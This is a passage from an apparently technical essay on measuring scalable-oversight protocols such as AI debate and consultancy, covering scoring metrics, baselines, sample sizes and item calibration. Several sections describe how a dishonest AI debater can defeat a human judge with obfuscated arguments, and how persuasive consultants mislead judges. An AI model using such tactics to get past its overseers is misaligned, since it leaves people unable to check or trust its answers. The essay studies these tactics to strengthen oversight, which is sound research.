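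Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is extremely hard to factor. The question is whether it has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater presents a test that shows it does, with a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of those claims must be false, but if the honest debater could always tell which, they could find a factor by repeating the question with different values of X.

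Barnes and Christiano didn't think this particular argument would fool a judge. The honest debater could explain that the proof is easy to check and factoring isn't, so failing to find a mistake in the proof means more than failing to find one in the factoring argument. They were more worried about the physics questions they had been studying. For each of these, they could apparently construct an obfuscated argument that was hard to tell from an honest one.

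Some true conclusions need long arguments, so the judge can't solve the problem by distrusting them. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding the error. The other 98% of the time, the judge sees 20 correct steps, just as they would in a sound argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes the problem in terms of computing time, with a dishonest debater quickly producing an argument that would take an honest one exponentially long to refute.

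The honest debater also can't always write out a complete argument for the judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a calculation may be short in a form an AI can check but impossibly long in a form a person can check. Debate is supposed to avoid the need to write out the long version by examining only a few of its branches, but the dishonest debater exploits this by making it unclear which branch contains the mistake.

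Ordinary item difficulty doesn't capture this because it is measured with particular arguments, or with none. A question may be easy for experts, and for judges who read a debate between unskilled debaters, but could become almost impossible once a debater learns to obfuscate. In the equation, the difficulty b would stay the same and the item-by-protocol term would fall, but only in debates where someone had found the strategy. Michael and colleagues labelled just one of the 24 debates their judges got wrong as confusing even for an attentive judge, but this is little reassurance because nobody had trained their debaters to find such arguments.

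To look for the problem, a testbed can use long arguments that contain an error in a known place. In half the debates, the researcher privately tells the honest debater where the error is. If judges are right 55% of the time without this help and 90% with it, finding the error was the obstacle. If they stay at 55%, the judges probably couldn't follow the explanation. The testbed also needs sound arguments of the same length and style, or judges could succeed by rejecting every long argument. Letting debaters practise against the judge first would make the test more demanding.

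Some newer protocols are designed to remove the advantage of obfuscation. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol in which one debater, the prover, divides a claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither debater can find the flaw in an argument, the estimator can give low probabilities that the prover can't challenge, and the argument fails.

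This protects the judge from obfuscated arguments, but it also rejects some correct ones. Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 independent claims all being true. If each has a 99.9% chance, the conclusion has a 90% chance. If each has a 99% chance, it has only a 37% chance. An honest prover can't win with an argument that depends on such small differences. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee that honest provers can win only when they have a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly. (An early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong, and the authors have since corrected it.)

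A researcher testing this protocol should record whether each item's correct answer has a stable argument. If it doesn't, the protocol may reject the answer however good the judge is, and the item will look hard even though giving the judge more information or expertise wouldn't help.

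## Scoring protocols without floor and ceiling effects

A protocol can raise a judge's score only if the assistants know answers that the judge doesn't. If an unaided judge gets 95% of the items right, even perfect help adds only 5 points, which is a ceiling effect. If the assistants don't know the missing answers either, the judge stays near the unaided score, which is a floor effect. In both cases the score barely changes, just as it would if the protocol didn't work.

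Khan and colleagues ran into both ceiling and floor effects before they settled on hidden stories. In early experiments, GPT-4 debated and judged questions from ten benchmarks, including MMLU, on which it already scored above 70% without debate. Debate was less accurate than the best simpler method on nine of the ten. They then tried GPQA, where GPT-4 scored below 40%, but the debaters seemed to lack the knowledge to build a persuasive argument. A ceiling can hide gains on the easier benchmarks, but it doesn't explain why debate did worse than the best simpler method, so the debaters must have talked the judge out of some right answers.

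### The same help on different scales

Ceilings also make it hard to compare how much a protocol helps different judges. Suppose debate raises every judge's log-odds of being right by 1, with no item-by-protocol term. A judge who starts at 50% rises to 73%, but one who starts at 90% rises only to 96%. The weaker judge's gain is almost four times as large in percentage points, even though both gain the same in log-odds. Conversely, a protocol that adds 10 points for both a judge at 50% and a judge at 85% raises the first judge's log-odds by 0.4 and the second's by 1.2.

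Percentage points suit a developer who wants to know how many mistakes a protocol prevents. Log-odds are better for checking whether two judges benefited equally from the same help, but they don't account for guessing. For example, on a two-option item with a guessing floor of 50%, one extra unit of ability raises a very weak judge's accuracy from 52% to 56% and a stronger judge's from 75% to 87%.

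Some interactions don't depend on the scale. Jiang and colleagues compared debate with their own protocol, in which the two models work through their disagreement together step by step. The weakest judge was 6.3 points more accurate with this protocol than with debate, but two stronger judges were 3.7 and 2.8 points less accurate. A ceiling doesn't explain this reversal, because stretching the scale can't turn a gain into a loss. The reversal could still be due to chance, since differences of about 3 points are very hard to detect with a few hundred items.

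### Accuracy gain and the share of the gap recovered

The simplest score for a protocol is its accuracy gain:

gain = accuracy with the protocol − naive baseline.

Khan and colleagues also calculated how much of the distance to the informed topline each protocol covered:

share of gap recovered = (accuracy with the protocol − naive baseline) / (topline − naive baseline).

Their main results show how much the choice matters.

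| | Model judges | Human judges, if the topline is 89% | Human judges, if the topline is 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive baseline | 48% | 60% | 60% |
| After debate | 76% | 88% | 88% |
| Informed topline | 92.5% | 89% | 100% |
| **Accuracy gain** | **28 points** | **28 points** | **28 points** |
| **Rise in log-odds** | **1.2** | **1.6** | **1.6** |
| **Share of gap recovered** | **62%** | **97%** | **70%** |

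Debate added 28 points for both models and people, but people benefited more on the other two measures. How much more depends on a topline that nobody measured. Khan and colleagues borrowed the 89% topline from Pang and colleagues, whose readers had the full text when answering the hard questions. Khan and colleagues expected 89% to be too low for their own experiment, because they had kept only questions that every untimed reader answered correctly. But 100% is probably too high, because some of those readers must have been lucky and new readers would miss a few of the same questions. With a topline of 95%, the share would be 80%.

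The naive baseline for people is also uncertain, and it comes from questions that were not in the main test. With a topline of 100%, debate would recover 76% of the gap if the true baseline were 50%, and 60% if it were 70%. The result for model judges is more secure because Khan and colleagues repeated the experiment on 400 questions and found that debate recovered 60% of the gap.

The share of the gap between baseline and topline that a protocol recovers becomes almost meaningless when the gap is small. With a baseline of 85% and a topline of 90%, one extra right answer in 100 changes the share by 20 percentage points. Researchers should always publish the baseline, topline and protocol accuracies beside it.

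### When accepting everything looks good

When most proposed answers are right, accuracy is a poor score for judges who accept or reject them one at a time. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right. A judge who accepts all of them is 75% accurate without catching any mistakes. A more careful judge who accepts 65 of the right answers and rejects 15 of the 25 wrong ones is 80% accurate, only 5 points higher.

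Macro-F1 separates these two judges much more clearly. It starts with a score for each kind of answer:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

For right answers, a hit is a right answer accepted, a false alarm is a wrong answer accepted, and a miss is a right answer rejected. For wrong answers, a hit is a wrong answer rejected, a false alarm is a right answer rejected, and a miss is a wrong answer accepted. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. The judge who accepts everything gets 0.86 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.43. The careful judge gets 0.87 and 0.60, for a macro-F1 of 0.73.

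*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* uses macro-F1 because consultancy makes judges more inclined to agree with the proposer, and accuracy could reward that habit. In the three pairs of models where debate helped, it lowered the share of wrong answers that judges accepted by 7.3 to 10.0 points and left the share of right answers they rejected about the same. These two error rates are easier to interpret than macro-F1, and they don't depend on how many of the proposed answers are right. If the careful judge had the same error rates but 95 of the 100 answers were right, the macro-F1 would fall from 0.73 to 0.60. The two errors also matter differently to a developer, because rejecting a right answer during training withholds a reward, while accepting a wrong one reinforces bad reasoning.

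### What a lie would earn

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure. They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which a model picks its own answer and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on school mathematics problems, it chose the right one more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore be more than 90% accurate without any oversight.

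Their alternative is the agent score difference. The researcher runs the protocol twice on each question, once with the model defending the true answer and once with it defending the false one:

agent score difference = log(p₁) − log(p₂).

p₁ is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the model defends it, and p₂ is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the model defends that instead. The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they needn't add up to 1. If p₁ is 0.8 and p₂ is 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms, ln p₁ − ln p₂, is 0.29. A positive difference means that a model trained for the judge's approval would score higher by telling the truth. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the difference is 0.

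The logarithms can produce odd results. A judge who gives true answers a probability of 2% and false ones 0.1% gets a difference of 3.0, despite considering both very unlikely. For their experiments, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a version based on squared errors, which ranges from −2 to 2 and so also avoids infinite scores.

| What the judge saw or did | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
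| Nothing but the question and the two answers | 1.24 |
| One argument for one answer | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, with questions from the judge (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Consultancy scored far below a single argument, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that talking to the consultant leaves a judge open to manipulation. That may be right, but the prompts also differed. They told consultants that their only goal was to convince the judge and that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct, but they generated the single arguments with the debater prompt. Using the same prompt in both conditions would show how much of the difference comes from the conversation.

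The testbed also had a ceiling problem. For a judge who sees no arguments, this version of the score equals 2(2p − 1), where p is the average probability the judge gives to the right answer. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored 1.24 without arguments, so its average probability was already 81%. When both debaters spoke at the same time, this rose to only about 85%.

OpenTrust is a good argument against measuring accuracy when the model chooses its own side. It is a much weaker argument against the method of Khan and colleagues, who made each consultant defend both answers and averaged the results, so a judge who believes everything scores 50%. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that in a debate between identical models that speak at the same time, the agent score difference is just another measure of how well the judge does.

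The new score also requires models that lie well when told to. Khan and colleagues' models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, which would make honesty look more rewarding than it would be against a skilled liar. An average can also obscure exceptions. If the difference is +1 on 90 questions and −1 on the other ten, the average is 0.8, but a model that could recognise those ten questions would score higher by lying on them. For this reason, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that later work should examine the worst cases.

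The two measures suit different claims. Someone deciding whether to accept an answer from a mostly truthful model needs to know how often accepting is right, and blind trust may be the best policy available. A developer who plans to train on the judge's verdicts needs to know what behavior those verdicts would reward.

### Which baselines are fair

When the model chooses its own answer, a protocol should have to do better than blindly trusting the model. Recchia and colleagues found this surprisingly difficult. In the first of their two studies, 192 people discussed questions with GPT-4, which was right on 75% of them. Half the participants first read GPT-4's arguments for both answers, which made them more accurate on the questions it had got wrong but gave no overall advantage. The study had an 85% chance of detecting even a small advantage of people with GPT-4's help over GPT-4 alone.

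A judge can also score higher than it would by accepting every answer from the model, without catching any mistakes. Suppose a judge knows 40 of 100 answers and guesses between two options on the rest, and a model is right on 70% of any group of questions. Each scores 70% alone. If the judge answers the 40 familiar questions and accepts the model's answers to the other 60, the total is 40 + 42 = 82%. Recchia and colleagues believe something like this contributed to the gains in Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment. The advantage disappears once the model correctly answers every question the judge knows. The judge's accuracy on the questions the model gets wrong is therefore a better test of oversight than the combined score.

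When the judge can't see the story, the naive baseline is easy to beat because almost any true information is better than none. Consultancy is harder to beat, but how much harder depends on the settings. Khan and colleagues had a model pick the most persuasive of several drafts for each argument. As the drafts became more persuasive, judges became more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. A highly persuasive consultant may be a realistic adversary, but it also makes debate look better by comparison. Extra rounds made debate look worse by comparison, because they improved model judges' accuracy in consultancy but not in debate. Before comparing protocols, researchers should use a separate set of items to choose the best settings for each one.

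Judges should also get the same amount of help under each protocol. Khan and colleagues limited consultants to 300 words a turn and each debater to 150, so that judges read equally long transcripts. Debate also takes more computing, because two models argue instead of one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tried two independent consultants on the coding problems to check whether the extra computing explained its results there, but they did not close the gap with debate.

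The hardest baseline for debate to beat may be a pair of consultants who argue for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments. Recchia and colleagues report that this was the strongest baseline in Arnesen and colleagues' 2024 study of trained debaters. If debate does no better, judges are benefiting from hearing both sides and not from the rebuttals.

### From the pilot to the final set

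A pilot can reveal most floor and ceiling effects before the full experiment begins. It should measure the naive baseline, the informed topline and how often the assistants answer correctly on their own. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, judges in the successful pairs ended up within 3 points of the critic's own macro-F1, so the critic's ability, not an expert's, in practice limited what debate could achieve.

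The researcher should set acceptable ranges before seeing any protocol's results. For a two-option testbed meant to show that debate helps judges who are guessing, reasonable ranges might be 45% to 60% for the naive baseline and at least 90% for both the topline and the assistants' accuracy. These ranges are matters of judgement and would differ for a testbed meant to support another claim. The rule for accepting a single item has to allow for chance. If 20 informed judges try each item and at least 17 must answer correctly for it to pass, an item with a true informed accuracy of 95% passes 98% of the time, and one with 70% passes 11% of the time.

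The items should also vary in how much help judges need to answer them. If one short quotation settles every question, judges may reach 95% accuracy with both debate and consultancy, and the testbed can't be used to rank the two protocols. A few trial debates and consultancies will show whether the items are too easy. For two-option items, a spread centred on about 80% accuracy after help gives the most information about the judge. The set should include some items that unaided judges usually get right, to show whether a protocol leads them to abandon correct answers.

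Results by difficulty band keep these different effects apart. The figures below are invented.

| Naive accuracy in the pilot | Items | Alone | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–60% | 120 | 50% | 65% | 75% |
| 60–80% | 40 | 70% | 75% | 80% |
| Above 80% | 40 | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| **All items** | **200** | **62%** | **70%** | **78%** |

Debate raises accuracy by 16 points overall but lowers it by 5 on the easiest items. With only 40 items in that band, the loss could easily be due to chance. If verdicts with and without debate differ on a fifth of the items, the standard error of the change is √(0.2/40), or about 7 points. A researcher who wants to know whether debate does harm needs many more easy items.

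To avoid regression to the mean, the answers used to sort items into bands must come from different judges than the answers used as the baseline.

### How many items a comparison needs

When researchers test two protocols on the same items, only the items with different verdicts help to tell the protocols apart. Suppose the verdicts differ on 20% of items and debate is 5 points more accurate than consultancy. Then debate alone is right on 12.5% of the items, and consultancy alone is right on 7.5%. McNemar's test asks whether a split this uneven could easily be due to chance. The number of items it needs is approximately

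n = (1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − g²))² / g²,

where d is the share of items with different verdicts and g is the difference in accuracy. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, which statisticians call 80% power. For a difference of 5 points,

n = (0.877 + 0.374)² / 0.0025 ≈ 626,

and for a difference of 10 points,

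n = (0.877 + 0.367)² / 0.01 ≈ 155.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses a slightly different formula, which gives about 620 and 149. Using different items for each protocol would be much less efficient, because a researcher would need nearly 1,100 items per protocol to tell 75% from 80%.

The 20% share of items on which verdicts differ is an assumption, and the required number of items rises almost in proportion to it. If verdicts differ on 35% of the items, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 1,100 items. The share may well be this high with human judges, because the two verdicts on an item must come from different people. A pilot is a sensible way to estimate the share. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) found that the rate at which models agreed on one part of a reading benchmark predicted their agreement on another part almost perfectly.

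The next table applies the 20% assumption to published test sizes, with one verdict per item under each protocol.

| Experiment | Items | Smallest difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | 47 | 18 points |
| Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues | 100 | 12 points |
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, logic | 120 | 11 points |
| Khan and colleagues, model judges | 400 | 6 points |
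| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, code | 976 | 4 points |

Only the largest of these tests could reliably detect a 5-point difference. The 18-point figure for Khan and colleagues' human judges is too pessimistic, because they collected 953 verdicts on the 47 questions, or about five per question under each of four protocols. If a quarter of the variance comes from real differences between questions, Miller's formula gives about 12 points with five verdicts per question. Even an unlimited number of verdicts would only reduce the figure to 9, because there are only 47 questions.

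Card and colleagues warn that small tests also exaggerate the effects they detect. With 47 items and one verdict on each, a difference has to reach about 13 points to be statistically significant. If the true difference is 10 points, every significant result in the right direction will overstate it.

Asking several questions about the same text can make results much less precise. On one reading benchmark, DROP, Miller found that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error, so matching the precision of independent questions would take about nine times as many. On another, RACE-H, the increase was only 10%. Making more comparisons also raises the risk of false positives. Comparing three protocols in pairs across three difficulty bands takes nine tests, and if no real differences exist and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is about 37%. *evalci*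 (2026), a Python library, calculates the number of items required, adjusts standard errors for related questions and corrects for multiple comparisons.

### Judges, items and repeated runs

A larger set of items can't make up for having only one judge if the claim is about judges in general. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, studied this problem with 350,000 scores that AI judges gave to answers from AI systems. The analysis uses generalizability theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how much each part of an experiment adds to the error. With protocols in place of AI systems, the error variance of a protocol's average score is

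V = A/I + B/J + C/(I × J) + D/(I × J × R),

where I is the number of items, J the number of judges and R the number of times each judge repeats each item. A measures how much the protocols' relative success varies from item to item, and B how much it varies from judge to judge. C covers effects specific to one judge and one item, and D covers changes when the same judge repeats the same item. A difference between two protocols has to reach about 1.96 × √(2V) to be statistically significant.

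B is divided only by the number of judges, so extra items and runs can't reduce it. Suppose A is 0.04, B is 0.002, and C and D add up to 0.18. With one run per judge, the results are as follows.

| Judges | Items | Verdicts per protocol | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 18 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 13 points |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 12 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 8 points |
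| 40 | 25 | 1,000 | 12 points |

A thousand verdicts are worth much more from ten judges than from one, but 40 judges with 25 items are too many judges and too few items. (A true difference exactly as large as the last column would reach significance only about half the time, so these figures are more lenient than the ones for 80% power.)

Anand found a similar balance in real data from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended prompts. With a budget of 360 judgements, the best design used 60 items and six judges. When one judge scored answers from six current models on a 0 to 5 scale, reliability could not exceed 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, however many items the benchmark had. This limit fell to 0.60 when the pool included older and weaker models. It rose to 0.99 when judges compared two answers instead of scoring them one at a time, but the same system then won 8.6 points more often when its answer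 came first.

One judge may still not be enough for a debate between two answers. Anand was comparing the quality of AI systems, and judges may agree about quality while responding very differently to debate. The five pairs in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* gained between −0.2 and 15.7 points, with an average of 9.0 and a standard error of about 3.4. If these pairs were a random sample of similar ones, the average gain for all such pairs could be anywhere from roughly −1 to 19 points. More items would hardly narrow that range, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only five pairs. The debaters and tasks varied along with the judges, so the spread in gains can't be attributed to the judges alone. For a claim about one named judge, the uncertainty comes only from the items and runs.

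Experiments with people probably need more judges than experiments with models. Anand found that human experts judging a set of article summaries disagreed about which systems were better roughly three to five times as much as AI judges did, relative to the real differences between the systems. Crowdworkers disagreed roughly twice as much as the experts.

Repeated runs are usually the least valuable use of a budget, and a single run was best at every budget Anand examined. Repeated runs are more useful when no further items are available. In an example of Miller's where question difficulty is spread evenly, collecting four answers per question instead of one halves the error variance, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. Miller also advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, just to make results steadier.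 Lowering it changes the behaviour under study and can increase the variance between questions.

For debates, a repeated run should be a new debate on the same item, not a second reading of the same transcript. Researchers should also check that repeated model calls return newly generated responses. In Anand's study, 99.8% of repeated calls initially returned a stored copy of the earlier response, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

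## Checking the measurements on new judges and as models improve

A researcher who has measured a set of items on one group of judges will usually want to reuse the items with other people, other models or next year's versions of the same models. If the new judges are simply better, every item becomes easier for them and the old ranking of items still holds. The old measurements fail when some items become harder or easier relative to the rest.

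### Comparing judges of equal ability

Test designers call this differential item functioning (DIF). An item shows DIF when equally able people from two groups have different chances of getting it right. Comparing the groups' raw accuracy is not enough, because one group may be better at every item.

Suppose 200 lay judges and 200 nurses each read a debate about Orley. The nurses are better judges overall, but many have seen infections spread through a ward, and they find the fever more convincing than the lay judges do. The researcher sorts everyone into bands by their score on the other items and compares nurses with lay judges within each band.

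| Score on the other items | Lay judges who chose the key | Nurses who chose the key |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 of 100 (50%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Middle | 42 of 60 (70%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| High | 36 of 40 (90%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| **All judges** | **128 of 200 (64%)** | **122 of 200 (61%)** |

Within each band the nurses do 10 to 20 points worse, but the totals differ by only 3 points because half the nurses are in the top band.

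The Mantel–Haenszel procedure combines the bands into one figure. In the notation of *Differential Item Functioning Among English Language Learners on a Large-Scale Mathematics Assessment*, A and B are the numbers of right and wrong answers from one group in a band, C and D are the same numbers for the other group, and T is the band's total. The combined odds ratio is

α = Σ(A × D/T) / Σ(B × C/T),

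which for the Orley item is

α = (10.0 + 10.5 + 5.1) / (4.3 + 4.5 + 2.3) ≈ 2.3.

Among judges with similar scores, a lay judge's odds of being right are 2.3 times a nurse's. Exam boards often convert this ratio to the delta scale by multiplying its natural logarithm by −2.35, which gives about −2.0 here. *Measurement invariance of the parent-reported Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire in autistic adolescents* treats absolute values below 1 as negligible and those of 1.5 or more as large, so this difference is large by those cut-offs. The researcher should still check each score band, because if the nurses did worse in the low band and better in the high one, the differences could cancel out in the overall ratio.

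The test needs many judges. With 200 in each group, the margin of error on the Orley figure is about 1.1 either way. With 40 in each group it would be about 2.6, so the same result could easily be due to chance.

### What to do with a flagged item

The American Board of Emergency Medicine, which certifies emergency doctors, has used this procedure since 2018. *Beyond the Score* (Joldersma, Kraus and Gottlieb, 2026) reports that it flagged 597 of 3,736 exam items over eight years. A panel of doctors recommended deleting 62 of them, and the editors deleted 48. The board deliberately flags more items than it expects to delete. It keeps an item if the difference comes from knowledge that emergency doctors need. For example, a question about Lyme disease can be fair even though doctors in some regions may know more about it.

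*Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) reached a similar conclusion after analysing 42,180 items from American school tests. Many of the words linked to DIF came from minor topics that the tests were meant to cover. A flag on the Orley item would therefore be a reason to ask nurses why they chose the fever. If they found it medically plausible, the researcher can keep the item and give it a separate difficulty for nurses. If a word in the option has a technical meaning that misled them, the researcher should rewrite the option.

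DIF analysis also can't detect a change that affects every item equally. If all the items became harder for nurses by the same amount, the nurses would look like weaker judges. The comparison is least reliable when many items shift in the same direction, because the scores used for matching shift too. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) treats this as the worst case when testing a method for choosing unaffected items.

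An item's difficulty seems to carry over to new conditions better than its discrimination, which is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave 102 language models the same 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages and fitted a two-parameter item response model to each language. Agreement between the languages, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination. W is 1 for identical rankings and would average about 0.09 for 11 random ones. Noise is probably not the main reason for the low agreement on discrimination, since two halves of the model pool agreed well within each language. The same models answered in every language, so translation alone was enough to change which items discriminated well.

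### Whether models can stand in for people

Human judges are expensive, so testbed builders may want to measure items on models and then use them with people. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this approach for reading comprehension in *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*. They gave 793 questions from Cambridge English exams to 42 language models and compared the results with statistics from real students.

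On the 502 questions used to compare wrong answers, the models' and students' choices of distractor correlated at 0.315. Distractor discrimination, which measures how a distractor's appeal changes with ability, correlated at only 0.086. The models' choices roughly indicated which wrong answers tempted students, but barely indicated whether those answers appealed more to weaker or stronger students. Models can therefore help shortlist distractors for people but can't confirm that those distractors work.

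Chen and colleagues also used the models' answers to estimate how well each whole item discriminated between students. Among items of the same proficiency level, the estimates had a correlation of 0.231 with the real values, compared with a median of 0.01 when models were asked to predict discrimination directly. Nearly all the useful variation came from using different models. Telling a model to answer as a weak student instead of a good one lowered its accuracy by only 0.56 points on average, and only 8 of the 42 models scored in the right order when told to act as low-, medium- and high-proficiency students.

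A correlation of 0.231 can still save editors some work. If they reviewed the 20% of items that the models rated worst, they would find 41% of the items that discriminated poorly among students, about twice as many as they would find in a random 20%. But the students were language learners answering exam questions, and nobody has made the same comparison for people who judge debates.

Models can also get the order of items roughly right while misjudging how hard they are. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty of a Brazilian national exam with 1,031 items. Better models may underestimate difficulty even more. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026), the newer GPT 5.4 was particularly likely to rate items as easier than they were. A testbed that relied on such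 estimates would contain questions much harder for people than its designers intended.

For claims about model judges, models are the right group to measure, but one model may not represent the others. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) extends IRT because items can systematically favour some models over others, even after accounting for overall ability. For claims about people, AISI asks, in the *Cognitive Science* part of its research agenda, for trials of oversight protocols with human participants and for ways to reduce systematic human errors. Measuring model judges would reveal those errors only if the models shared them.

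### Whether people and models respond differently to debate

Carro and colleagues found that debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% but had mixed effects on model judges. These results don't firmly establish that debate works for people but not for models, because the human gain comes from only 92 of the study's 507 participants. Those 92 also started with unusually low accuracy. In the other four experiments, people's accuracy before they saw any arguments was between 50% and 52%. If the low start was partly due to chance, some of the gain would have happened without a debate.

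Two of the other experiments also had people read a debate and answer again before discussing it with anyone. Pooling them with the main experiment gives 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. The gain of 10 points, with a margin of error of about 5, is smaller than the headline figure but less likely to depend on chance variation in one group.

Without instructions about what to believe, the five commercial models started at between 85% and 93% accuracy, much higher than the human judges, so they had little room to improve. In log-odds, GPT-5.2 gained 0.5 and Gemini 3 Flash 0.6, slightly more than the 0.4 for the pooled human judges. Their high starting accuracy could therefore explain why these two models' gains look small in percentage points, but not why Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate.

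To lower the starting point, Carro and colleagues ran each model once with a prompt giving it a true general belief about the topic and once with a false one. The table compares these runs with people, about half of whom already held a false general belief.

| Judge | No induced belief | True and false beliefs together | False beliefs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, main experiment | – | 41% → 58% | 20% → 44% |
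| People, three experiments pooled | – | 48% → 59% | 28% → 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 79% | 52% → 51% | 13% → 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 90% | 52% → 53% | 17% → 6% |
| GPT-4o | 86% → 85% | 54% → 61% | 18% → 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% → 96% | 53% → 54% | 6% → 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% → 91% | 50% → 60% | 4% → 20% |

With induced beliefs, the models started close to the pooled human figure. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro then gained 7 and 10 points, which is not clearly different from the human gain. The other three hardly changed, and they differ from people by more than chance would explain. The models' average gain was about 0 without induced beliefs and 3.5 points with them. By this rough measure, the starting point explains about a third of the difference between people and models.

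Even that comparison may not be fair, because a model with an induced belief is wrong for a different reason than a person is. A person who thinks supersonic airliners never existed has probably not heard of Concorde, while a model told to think so still has Concorde in its training data. The prompt also told models to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. GPT-5.2 may have fallen from 17% to 6% because it followed the first instruction more closely, rather than because the false side persuaded it.

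A fairer test would use facts that neither people nor models know. Khan and colleagues' hidden stories come close, and debate about them raised accuracy by 28 points for both people and models. Carro and colleagues themselves suggest a similar explanation, that debate helps most when it supplies missing information and less when a judge has to revise a belief. The difference between people and models may therefore depend heavily on the kind of item.

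Argument order also affects some of the results for smaller models. With no induced belief, Llama-3.1-8B was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42% of the time when it came second. Averaging the two makes debate look harmful on every kind of claim, but the main problem is that this judge favours whichever argument it reads first.

The study can't show which claims work differently for people and models. It had 100 claims, so the 92 people in the main experiment provided fewer than one judgement per claim on average. A differential item functioning (DIF) analysis would need hundreds of people to judge each claim, or at least each claim in a small shared set.

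### Items that become too easy

Items also become outdated as models improve. When Chollet and colleagues introduced ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, in May 2025, the best reported score was 3%, from OpenAI's o3. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

A debate study on these puzzles in 2025 would have had a floor effect, because the assistants could solve hardly any of them. The same study with GPT-6.2 Astra as the assistant could test whether debate helps the judge, provided that the judge still couldn't solve the puzzles alone. A judge that scores 90% unaided would cause a ceiling effect, because it would have little room to improve.

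An item that becomes easy for the assistant therefore usually becomes more useful, except in a study that relies on the assistant's own mistakes. At 3% accuracy, 1,000 answers include 970 wrong ones, but at 95.8% they include only 42. The researcher then has to assign the assistant wrong answers to defend, and a model that can answer correctly may defend them badly.

Once an item becomes easy for a judge, it no longer poses an oversight problem for that judge and belongs with the easy items researchers keep to check whether a protocol does harm.

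A researcher can postpone this by keeping an old model as the judge, but then the gap between judge and assistant widens with every new assistant. If debate becomes less effective over the years, the debaters may have become more persuasive, rather than the items having changed.

Human judges improve more slowly than models, unless they use AI. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends measuring how well an AI does alone on every item in a test that permits AI. In its simulations, a current model could do many tasks that designers had made difficult in familiar ways. The same check is useful where AI is forbidden, because if online participants secretly ask a chatbot, the naive baseline will measure the chatbot's ability instead of theirs.

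### Linking old and new versions

A testbed that lasts for several years needs new items, which the researcher has to put on the same difficulty scale as the old ones. The usual method is to include some old items, called anchors, in the new version. Suppose the researcher calibrates both versions with the one-parameter model and sets the average ability of each group of judges to 0. Each anchor then has two difficulty estimates, one from each version.

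| Anchor | Difficulty with the old judges | Difficulty with the new judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | −1.3 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.0 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.4 | −1.5 | 1.9 |

Four anchors became about 0.7 easier, which suggests that the new judges are 0.7 units more able on average. Adding 0.7 to a new item's difficulty puts it on the old scale, so an item measured at 0.1 becomes 0.8. Anchor 5 became much easier than the others, perhaps because the judges had seen it before. Including it would raise the adjustment to 0.94 and make every new item look harder than it is. The researcher should leave anchor 5 out and investigate.

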